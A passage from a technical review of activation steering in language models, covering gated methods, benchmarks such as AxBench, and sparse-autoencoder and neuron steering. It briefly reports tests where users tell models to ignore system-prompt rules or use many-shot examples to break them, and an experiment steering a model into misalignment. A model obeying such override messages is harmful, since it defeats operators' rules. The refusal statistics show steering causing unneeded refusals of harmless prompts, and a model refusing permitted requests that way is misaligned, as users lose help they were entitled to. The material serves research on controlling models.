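To find c for harmful requests, the researchers used 4,050 harmful prompts written by a language model and as many harmless instructions. They averaged the activations over each prompt and extracted c with principal component analysis. They then searched for the combination of layer, threshold and comparison (above or below the threshold) that gave the highest F1 score, which is high only if the gate catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it catches are harmful. In the chat model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. CAST is a borderline case of a learned classifier because its threshold is fitted to labelled examples, but its direction is extracted rather than trained to predict labels.

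The researchers tested the gate on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | No gate | Gate | Harmless: unsteered | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
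| OLMo | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

The gate prevented nearly all the refusals of harmless prompts, but it also missed some harmful ones. Hermes 2 Pro refused 441 harmful prompts with the ungated vector and 375 with the gated one. Both conditions used the same behaviour vector, so the improvement on harmless prompts comes entirely from the gate.

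This was a fairly easy test for the gate. The harmful test prompts came from the Sorry-Bench collection, and the language model had written the harmful training prompts as variations on prompts from that collection. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same source as each other.

Lee and colleagues also reversed the comparison, so that a model refused everything except one kind of request, such as health questions. This worked even for requests of kinds not in the training data, such as questions about gambling or malware, because the model only had to detect that they were not about health. It worked less well when the permitted topic was similar to the others; for example, restricting a model to legal questions was harder than restricting it to hate speech.

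### When to intervene, judging by the answer

A prompt often shows whether a request is harmful, but not whether the model will answer it truthfully. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, trained a classifier on TruthfulQA and found that its probabilities for the questions alone were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together to be very useful. Their method therefore checks the answer as the model writes it.

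Like ITI, the method trains a probe on every attention head and keeps the most accurate, in this case 24. After each new token, it averages the probability of an untruthful answer over these heads:

d = average of (1 − p(true))

If d is above a threshold β, the model has probably already written something wrong. The method then deletes the last 10 tokens and writes them again, adding each head's probe weights with a strength of

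r = αd

It steers the rest of the answer in the same way. With α = 60 and β = 0.5, a score of 0.55 gives a strength of 33, while a score of 0.45 results in no steering.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested each version on Llama 2 7B Chat. The multiple-choice column gives the share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first.

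| Version | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| Every answer steered at a fixed strength (ITI) | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Decision based on the question only | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| Decision based on the answer, no backtracking | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Backtracking, fixed strength | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| Full method | 80.6% | 48.7% |

Without backtracking, written answers were worse than with no steering, probably because the model had to continue an answer that had started badly. Varying the steering strength improved multiple-choice accuracy but slightly lowered the score for written answers.

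The full method's written answers were no more truthful than ITI's (93.9% compared with 94.5%), but the gate kept more of them informative (85.8% compared with 80.6%).

Cheng and colleagues also tried CAST on these questions. It scored 58.3%, well below the unsteered model, although part of the problem may have been its vector rather than its gate. A version of the backtracking method that needs no trained probe compares each activation with the averages for truthful and false answers, and steers with the mean-difference vector. It scored 83.9% on written answers, higher than the version with probes, and 46.1% on multiple-choice questions, slightly lower. The ability to go back and rewrite seems to have mattered more than the detector's design.

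### Calculating the strength, or doing nothing

All the methods so far leave someone to find a suitable strength by trial and error. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, replaced this search with a calculation. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe to predict the model's error on a question, w·h, where the error is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. It then looks for the smallest change v that brings the predicted error down to a target τ. The solution is

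v = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w if w·h > τ, and v = 0 otherwise

Suppose w = (0.1, 0.2), h = (2, 3) and τ = 0.5. The predicted error is 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. Since ‖w‖² = 0.05 and 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, the change is −6w, or (−0.6, −1.2). The new activation is (1.4, 1.8), and its predicted error is 0.5. An activation whose predicted error is below 0.5 does not change.

A lower predicted error does not guarantee a better answer. MERA therefore tests 10 values of τ on a separate set of labelled questions and uses the best one only if it improves accuracy by more than

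√(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

Here K is the number of values tested, N is the number of questions, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong, which the researchers set to 1%. To pass, a value must improve accuracy by more than 12 percentage points with 250 questions, or by more than 6 with 1,000. If no value passes, MERA does not steer at all.

The researchers tested MERA on six small models and five tasks, including spam detection, sentiment and exam questions, and read off each model's answer in two ways. This makes 60 cases. Counting the cases in their results, rounded to two decimal places, gives the following:

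| Method | Better | Worse | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, fixed strength | 18 | 25 | 17 |
| Mean difference with MERA | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| MERA with its error probe | 24 | 2 | 34 |

With the mean-difference vector, MERA eliminated all the harmful cases, mostly by not intervening. The comparison does not fully isolate the gate's effect, because the fixed-strength version changed one layer while MERA could change all of them. With its own error probe, MERA made answers worse in only two cases, both very slightly. It rarely helped on exam questions.

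MERA's calibration can also suppress a useful intervention. In one spam test, adding the weights of an ordinary true-or-false probe at a fixed strength corrected 88% of a model's errors when the researchers took the model's answer from the end of the prompt. When they took it from the generated text, the same intervention made every correct answer wrong. With MERA's calibration, steering with that probe had no effect in either case.

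MERA needs correct answers for every new task, so it suits classification better than open-ended writing. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) also points out that MERA's evaluation did not measure whether the steered text was still plausible.

### Scaling the push with a probe

MERA calculates its change from the same direction it uses to predict errors, which ties it to one kind of steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separated the two. Their method, DSAS, first posted in 2025, multiplies any existing intervention by the output of a probe. For a steering vector, this gives

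h → h + g(h)αv, where g(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

If the probe classifies a token as clearly toxic and g(h) is 0.9, the method shifts the token's activation by 90% of the usual amount. If g(h) is 0.02, the activation hardly changes.

The probe needs little data. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, and used another 32 harmless sentences to make the steering vector. To keep the probe from separating so few examples by chance, they first reduced each activation to five numbers. They had no labels showing which words made a sentence toxic, so they trained the probe on each sentence's average activation and then applied it to individual tokens.

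An informal test on a harmless topic illustrates the gate's effect. The researchers made vectors that steer a model away from bananas and added them while it continued a story beginning "Once upon a time". Without the gate, two of the three methods they tried turned the story into something about computer code. When the gate was used, the model wrote about an old man and his children or friends under all three methods.

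For toxicity, they applied DSAS to CAA, ITI and LinEAS, which learns to rescale and shift each entry of an activation. To compare the methods at a similar loss in general performance, they chose the strength for each that gave the least toxic text without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows the toxicity of the output.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
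|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA + DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |

These results separate the effect of the gate from the effect of a better intervention. Adding the gate reduced toxicity in all nine comparisons. Replacing CAA with the more elaborate LinEAS, without a gate, helped only in the smallest Qwen model and made the other two results worse. But in Gemma, plain CAA did slightly better than MERA and much better than CAST, even though both of those methods have gates.

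Wikipedia articles and exam questions rarely open the gate, so the steering strength can go higher before the side effects reach the limit. The gate does not make the vector itself more effective. At the same strength, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found slightly more toxicity with the gate than without it. If the probe cannot tell toxic text from harmless text, its output stays near the middle of its range and the method goes back to steering everything.

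### The same vector with and without a gate

Steering can also make a model abstain on questions it would otherwise get wrong. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests whether this is possible without losing correct answers, using 4,000 factual questions and three models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. The experiment steers the models with a mean-difference vector for "unknown", with and without a gate controlled by a probe.

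At the same strength, the gate reduced the loss of correct answers from 7 percentage points to 2 in LLaMA, and from 3 to 0.8 in Qwen. But it also reduced the intended increase in abstentions on errors the model was uncertain about, to 65% of its ungated size in LLaMA and 84% in Qwen. In Gemma, the gate had little effect on either.

A fairer comparison lowers the strength of the ungated vector until both versions lose the same number of correct answers. The increase in abstentions on uncertain errors was then:

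| Model | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 25 points | 29 points |
| Qwen | 12 points | 25 points |
| Gemma | 15 points | 17 points |

The gate helped in all three models, but the improvement was large only in Qwen. In the other two, lowering the steering strength alone produced most of the gate's benefit.

### One gate for each dimension

Even when a gate opens for the right token, the vector still changes every entry of the activation, including entries that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added two more gates, which decide separately for each entry, or dimension:

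h → h + αg(h)(s ⊙ m(h) ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, g(h) is the gate from CAST or DSAS, and s and m(h) are lists of zeros and ones.

The list s stays fixed and has a 1 for each dimension that reliably separates examples of the unwanted behaviour from other examples. The researchers calculated an AUROC for every dimension and kept the dimensions whose AUROC was at least seven standard errors from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, this means below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

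The list m(h) changes with every token. It has a 1 for each dimension whose current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the desired one, assuming that both sets of values follow a bell curve. Suppose a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The method then steers this dimension only when its value is above 1. A value of 0.3 already looks harmless, and pushing it further would only disturb the model.

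None of this requires training a classifier, because the gates use only averages, spreads and rankings from the examples that produced the vector. With the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS experiment, the share of toxic outputs was:

| Method | Gemma 3 (4B) | Qwen 3 (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS + fixed gate s | 2.06% | 3.18% |
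| DSAS + changing gate m | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS + both (GAPS) | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The steering vector was the same throughout, so the gains come from the gates. Most of the improvement came from the gate that responds to the current token. Adding the fixed gate helped further in Gemma but slightly hurt results in Qwen. The researchers also tried to remove seven ordinary concepts, such as babies and footballs, from generated text. In Gemma, mentions of these concepts fell to 53% of their usual level with GAPS and to 68% with DSAS alone.

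The changing gate assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally common, a limitation Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge. If only 1% of text is toxic, a value in the example above would have to exceed 3.3, rather than 1, before the text was more likely to be toxic than harmless. The gate therefore opens too easily in ordinary use, although the side effects stayed within the limits in these tests.

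### Predicting whether steering will work

A classifier can also judge the intervention itself. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* trains one on 1.42 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The answers cover 50 prompts and 150 concepts, from using emojis to speaking as a caring friend. The steering used both mean-difference and probe vectors at many strengths. GPT-5-nano labeled each answer by whether the steering was too weak to show the concept, successful, or too strong for the answer to be coherent.

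Only 11% to 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include answers generated at many strengths that were obviously too low or too high. But the useful range of strengths also differed greatly between concepts, and for some concepts a small increase changed the output from unaffected to nonsensical. Simple features of the text, such as emojis and capital letters, were the hardest to produce. Mean-difference vectors succeeded more often than probe vectors in Qwen (18.7% against 10.7%), but slightly less often in the other two models.

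The steered model writes up to six tokens, and the predictor then runs the unsteered model on the same text, so any difference between their activations comes from steering. The classifier, a large set of small decision trees, uses how far the activations have moved, whether they moved in the direction of the steering vector, and how this changes from token to token. The first two tokens provided over 75% of the useful information.

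The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three groups. For mean-difference vectors, the predictor scored about 0.80 on concepts it had seen with other prompts and about 0.72 on 30 new concepts. For probe vectors, it scored 0.68 to 0.74 on the seen concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on the new ones.

It was best at spotting steering that was too strong, catching 87% to 93% of these cases. It was worst at recognising success, and labelled the steering as too weak for 20% to 37% of successful answers. A system that relied on these predictions would often increase the strength when it was already high enough.

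The predictor is still useful for choosing a strength, because a researcher can try the most promising ones first. With up to 20 attempts, this found a successful strength about 98% as often as trying all of them, while generating only 11% as many tokens. A language model still had to judge the full answers.

A simpler measure may be enough to rule out steering for some concepts in advance. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses linear accessibility, which is how well a linear readout tied to the model's output can recover a concept. In five models, it correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. For some facts, a non-linear probe could find the information in the middle layer of Gemma 2, but linear accessibility there was zero and steering had no effect.

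### Labels, false alarms and missed cases

The amount of labelled data ranges from 64 sentences for the DSAS gate to more than a million judged answers for the steerability predictor. More labels do not remove the need to tune the method for each model. Useful CAST thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmful prompts in Zephyr. In the backtracking method, thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5 worked about equally well, but at 0.6 the quality of written answers dropped sharply. Missed errors are a more likely explanation for this drop than the excessive intervention Cheng and colleagues suggest, because in their formula a higher threshold means fewer interventions.

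False alarms matter more when the unwanted behaviour is rare. CAST raised Zephyr's refusal rate by 52 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 6.6 points on harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful, it would add about 52 correct refusals and 650 unnecessary ones. With the figures for Hermes 2 Pro, the counts would be 64 and about 140. This problem is easy to miss on a balanced test set, which has similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

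Detectors can transfer well between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes moved from one model to another kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the new model, while transferred steering vectors had 30% to 79% of the effect of the new model's own vector. But the questions the models could not answer overlapped only moderately, so a transferred probe may miss knowledge gaps specific to the new model.

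A detector can also fail when it is applied to a different part of the text. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a model's answers to medical questions, using a probe that estimates whether the model will be right. The probe gave a probability below 50% for more than 93% of the tokens before the final answer, so steering was on almost all the time. A stricter threshold of 30% reduced this to 61% of tokens, but accuracy on 300 questions rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

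The best gated version raised accuracy from 60.0% to 62.7%. It corrected 45 wrong answers but spoiled 37 right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steering every answer with a fixed vector significantly lowered accuracy. The gate limited this damage, but it could not make up for a vector that did not correct medical errors.

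## Benchmarks against classifiers, prompts and fine-tuning

Most studies of gates use one or two behaviours, with their own data and their own measure of success, so their results are hard to compare. AxBench (Wu and colleagues) runs about a dozen methods on the same two tests. The first tests whether a method can recognise texts that contain a concept, and the second tests whether it can make a model bring that concept into its answers without spoiling them. The methods rank very differently on the two tests.

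### How AxBench works

A concept in AxBench is a short description, such as "terms related to apple trees". The descriptions are automatic labels from sparse autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. AxBench has four sets of 500 concepts, from two layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and two of the 9-billion-parameter model.

For each concept, a method learns from 144 examples written by a language model, half of which contain the concept. The detection test measures the method's AUROC on new texts.

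For the steering test, the researchers take 10 everyday instructions per concept from a public collection called AlpacaEval. The steered model answers each of them at several strengths, in at most 128 tokens. A judge, which is also a language model, gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (c), how well it follows the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

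score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model that answers every question with a list of apple varieties scores 0. Five of the instructions are used to choose the steering strength, and the other five are used to calculate the reported score.

This table puts the main results of the two tests side by side, averaged over the four sets of concepts:

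| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, labelled feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting means different things in the detection and steering columns. For detection, a language model reads the text and rates how strongly the concept is present. For steering, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to some weight matrices. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns a small matrix that edits the prompt's activations at several layers.

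### Detection and steering scores

The best detectors are nearly tied. Even a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.914, so many of these concepts are easy to recognise from vocabulary. This makes the detection test useful for identifying bad methods but not very useful for ranking good ones.

The steering scores are much further apart. Every rating is a whole number, so an answer with no zeros scores between 1 and 2. The average of 0.239 for mean-difference vectors therefore means that between 12% and 24% of the answers steered with them had no zeros. The range is 5% to 10% for probes and 45% to 89% for prompting. The simple vectors usually either failed to bring in the concept or ruined the answer.

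Probes steer less than half as well as mean-difference vectors, although both are derived from the same examples. Li and colleagues had earlier found in Inference-Time Intervention that mean-difference vectors steer better than probes.

For sparse autoencoders, Wu and colleagues compared choosing a feature by its automatic label with choosing the one that had the best AUROC on the training examples. The second method raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157.

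### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction w for both jobs. It scores each token's activation h with

a = max(h·w, 0)

A positive score indicates that the token is related to the concept, and the scores can be used directly for detection. During training, the method also takes the k highest scores in the text and uses their average as the steering strength for every token:

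h → h + (average of the k highest scores) w

If the scores are 0, 1, 4 and 6 and k is 2, the method adds 5w everywhere. Training adjusts w to minimise

−log p(answer containing the concept | instruction, with the change above) + λ × (sum of all scores outside the top k)

The first term rewards a direction that makes the model write about the concept. The second pushes the remaining scores (0 and 1 in the example) towards zero, so that w responds to only a few relevant tokens. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

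ReFT-r1 detects about as well as a probe and steers more than five times as well, so better steering does not require worse detection. Unlike ReFT-r1, a probe gets no training signal from the model's output. ReFT-r1's score still varied by layer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it was 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31.

Prompting beat it in all four sets. The margin was small in the smaller model at layer 10 (0.698 to 0.633), but in the larger model at layer 31 prompting scored more than twice as high (1.072 to 0.401).

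### What the design of AxBench favours

The benchmark favors prompting because the task, mentioning a named topic, is easy to put into words and the models had been trained to follow instructions. Prompting scored about 0.7 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while the scores of mean-difference vectors stayed about the same. The gap therefore grew with model size, but two models with no more than 9 billion parameters are limited evidence for what happens in much larger ones.

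The automatic labels mostly disadvantage sparse autoencoders. If a feature's label is wrong, the autoencoder is penalized for steering towards something else, whereas a mean-difference vector or ReFT-r1 learns from the examples and doesn't depend on feature labels. On the other hand, an autoencoder supposedly has a feature for every concept in the benchmark, which would not be guaranteed if the concepts were chosen independently.

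Slow problems such as repetition are less likely to appear in short answers. The AI judge also makes mistakes. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a model steered towards ornithology described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept. Another model, steered towards Spain, wrote a code comment in Spanish and also got 0. Jørgensen and Hansen had a small group of Danish students rate some of the texts too. The students tended to give higher scores than the judge, but the trial produced no clear evidence that the judge's scores favour some steering methods over others.

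The harmonic mean is also only a rough way to compare methods at an equal loss of quality. A method that always includes the concept but sometimes produces garbled text can get the same score as one that produces fluent text but often omits the concept. Unlike the toxicity tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, AxBench sets no limit on loss in general performance, and it does not test whether a steered model can still do arithmetic or recall facts.

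### Training steering vectors on pairs of answers

Some of the same researchers suspected that the steering vectors in AxBench had been trained badly. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) kept the benchmark and changed the training. Their method, RePS (reference-free preference steering), learns from 72 pairs of answers per concept. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one contains the concept.

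With the vector added, the answer with the concept should become more probable than the plain one. RePS measures this with

Δ⁺ = β × (log p(concept answer) / its length) − (log p(plain answer) / its length)

Dividing by the length keeps the longer answer from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. The weight β is how much higher the unsteered model's log-probability is for the plain answer than for the other answer, with a minimum of 1. An answer about programming that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge is very improbable under the unsteered model, so β is large and the example counts more in training.

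A second quantity, Δ⁻, swaps the roles of the two answers. The plain answer should win when the model can't use the direction at all, so RePS removes whatever positive part of the activation lies along the vector w:

h → h − (max(h·w, 0) / ‖w‖²) w

Training then minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function. The steering strength varies randomly between training steps. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that this made training much more stable, and also used it with the ordinary training method to keep the comparison fair.

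The table averages the steering scores over the four original sets of concepts. Ordinary training maximizes the probability of the concept answer, without using a plain answer for comparison.

| What the training adjusts | Ordinary training | RePS |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| LoReFT | 0.75 | 0.77 |

RePS helped in each case, but it accounts for the smaller part of the progress. Mean-difference vectors had scored 0.24 on the same concepts. Fitting a vector to the model's output, with well-chosen settings, raised the score to 0.65 without using preferences between answers. These results are strong evidence for training a steering vector by its effects, but weaker evidence for using RePS to do it.

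BiPO, an earlier method that also trained vectors on pairs of answers, averaged only 0.19. It measures each answer's probability relative to the unsteered model, which discourages large departures from normal behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues think this is why it fails on concepts that a normal answer would never mention.

All this takes more work than subtracting two averages. For each combination of method and training objective, the researchers tried 72 settings in the smaller models and 168 in the larger ones. Someone with little time who wants to steer only one behaviour may reasonably prefer the subtraction, though probably not if the score matters most.

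Better-trained methods sometimes beat prompting in the 2-billion-parameter model. A RePS vector scored 0.756 at layer 10, where prompting scored 0.698, but it lost at layer 20 by 0.606 to 0.731. LoRA with RePS beat prompting at both layers. In the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting beat the best vector by 1.075 to 0.892.

Wu, Yu and colleagues then moved to two Gemma 3 models, using 100 concepts and answers of up to 768 tokens:

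| Method | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.651 | 0.436 |

These scores are not comparable with those for Gemma 2, because the researchers also revised the concept data. A trained vector reached a little over 80% of the score for prompting, and RePS hardly improved on ordinary training in the 12-billion-parameter model. The simplest intervention scored best, reversing the order found in the small models. The researchers suggest that LoRA and LoReFT might have done better with a longer search for settings.

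### Suppressing a concept

Subtracting the same vectors can keep a concept out of an answer. To score this, Wu, Yu and colleagues replaced the concept rating c with 2 − c and used instructions that invited the model to include the concept. Prompting again did best, scoring 1.297 and 1.258 in the two Gemma 3 models, compared with 1.035 and 1.031 for RePS vectors.

The methods ranked differently when users' messages told the model to ignore its system prompt. The researchers wrote 20 rules of the kind a company might put in a system prompt. For most of the rules, they used code to check whether the answers complied.

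| Defence | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the user's message | 0.320 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS vector | 0.952 or 0.518 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The two figures for Gemma 2 are for layers 20 and 31, and the layer 31 figure is slightly worse than the ordinary system prompt's. So the vector was not more robust in every case, contrary to the paper's conclusion, although its lead was wide in the larger models. Larger models more readily followed the user's instruction to disregard the earlier one. A user's message cannot cancel the vector, because the researcher keeps subtracting it whatever the text contains.

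In a second attack, the prompt contained a long series of questions and answers that broke the rule, to encourage the model to do the same. The vector did much better than a system prompt placed at the beginning and about as well as one repeated after the user's message. But repeating the system prompt sometimes leads the model to reveal it.

These are the clearest results in favour of steering in any of the AxBench experiments, and they come from a setting the original benchmark left out. Prompting works very well with a fixed instruction and a cooperative user, but the ranking of methods on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how they perform against an adversarial user.

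### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen thought that AxBench had been unfair to sparse autoencoders. They found that, with better labels, autoencoder features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. This result is more modest than the claim in their subtitle that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They treated each feature as a small classifier that predicted a tag if the feature was active on more than a threshold fraction of a post's tokens. They then matched tags to features by how well the features predicted them, using a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common a tag is.

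They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's next token. They kept the best 50 of the remaining matches for each forum.

To steer, they fixed the chosen feature at a value α while leaving the others as they were. Since an autoencoder's decoder adds up one direction per feature, this is the same as

h → h + (α − z)d

where z is the feature's current value and d its direction. If the feature is already at α, nothing changes. They tried values from 100 to 575 and chose the best for each feature separately, using 20 instructions. In their account, the original benchmark had used one strength for all features.

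The procedure was tuned on layer 32 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using seven of the forums. Features also steered reasonably well on the other four forums and at layer 17, which were not used for tuning.

On the concept rating alone, features scored close to prompting, so the labels did describe what the features make the model write about. Most of the remaining gap came from damage to the rest of the answer. When Jørgensen and Hansen increased a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City. That answer got full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction. Increasing a feature for alcohol worked better. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

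The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two methods were tested on different concepts. LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark, while the features were tested on new, simpler concepts that the researchers chose because a feature matched them well. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, and LoRA might well have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain it. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same procedure.

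Their results nevertheless show that the labels and the choice of features caused part of the low score in AxBench. When they went back to the old automatic labels for the features their procedure had selected, those features still steered better than random ones. Leaving out the check on each feature's influence over the next token made only a modest difference, which surprised the researchers because every other step in the procedure measures correlation.

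That won't hold for every feature. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on the inner workings of language models, reported on 10 groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt when the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number. For a prompt asking for the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to represent blue, but the texts that activated one of them most strongly were not specifically about blue. A label can therefore describe a feature adequately but be too loose to identify which feature the model is using.

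Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as a controlled way to damage a model. They consider it useful for checking a feature's label but less useful for writing good answers, and they do not recommend their method for products.

### Single neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but somebody has to train it. A model's own neurons don't require even that. The MLP in each layer consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum with one term for each:

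MLP(h) = a₁(h)d₁ + a₂(h)d₂ + …

A neuron's activation a depends on the text, while its vector d is fixed in the model's weights. Researchers can use the same neuron to detect a concept, by reading a, or to steer the model towards it, by adding a multiple of d.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried both in open-weight models as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that activated them most and what they contributed to the output. Neither method used labelled examples.

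The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer the model worked about as well as using trained methods. Labels therefore helped with detection but made little difference to steering.

Together with AxBench, this result makes it harder to justify choosing a steering vector by how well it classifies. In AxBench, probes were excellent detectors but the worst at steering, while neurons in the other experiments steered well despite being mediocre detectors. A neuron has an advantage over a probe for steering because the model itself adds the neuron's vector d to the residual stream during normal operation.

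The method suits someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, a task that by definition has no labelled examples. A trained classifier is still better at detecting a known kind of harmful text.

### One method for steering and monitoring

Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, took the opposite route and built both tools from a trained classifier. The classifier is non-linear, so to get a single direction from its gradient ∇f, they average over the training examples:

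M = average of ∇f(h)∇f(h)ᵀ

The leading eigenvector of the matrix M is the direction along which the classifier's output changes most, on average. The training procedure, called a recursive feature machine, uses M to give more weight to the directions that most affect the output, refits the classifier, and repeats this a few times. The leading eigenvector of the final M becomes the steering vector for that layer.

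For a linear probe, this calculation returns the probe's weights, so any advantage over an ordinary probe must come from the curved boundary or the repeated fitting.

Beaglehole and colleagues steered models towards hundreds of concepts and found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. They also report that steering sometimes improved a model's abilities more than ordinary prompting did. For monitoring, they measured activations along several concept directions in every layer and trained a classifier on all the measurements together. This classifier detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than language models that judged the text directly.

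The detector and the steering vector are one method in the sense that both start from the same calculation. But the detector also draws on many directions and has a second stage of training, none of which is used to change the model. This fits the pattern in AxBench, where information that improves a classifier often does not help with steering.

Prompting won most of the comparisons in AxBench, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the other study's findings, because the two studies use different tasks and prompts. One mostly measures whether a concept appears in an answer, while the other also includes tests of ability.

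### Steering the weights instead

Fine-tuning in AxBench means training a model to produce one kind of answer. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, borrowed the idea of contrast from steering vectors and applied it to weights. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract:

W → W + k(W₊ − W₋)

Here W₊ and W₋ are the weights of the two copies, and k is the strength. Both copies also learn things unrelated to the behaviour, such as the length and format of the training answers. If both copies learn these equally, the subtraction removes them, as it does in Activation Addition.

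Fierro and Roger used this contrastive weight steering to reduce sycophancy and, as an experiment, to make a model misaligned. They compared it with activation steering on prompts unlike the training data. Weight steering often affected a wider range of prompts and could change behaviour further before the model's general abilities declined.

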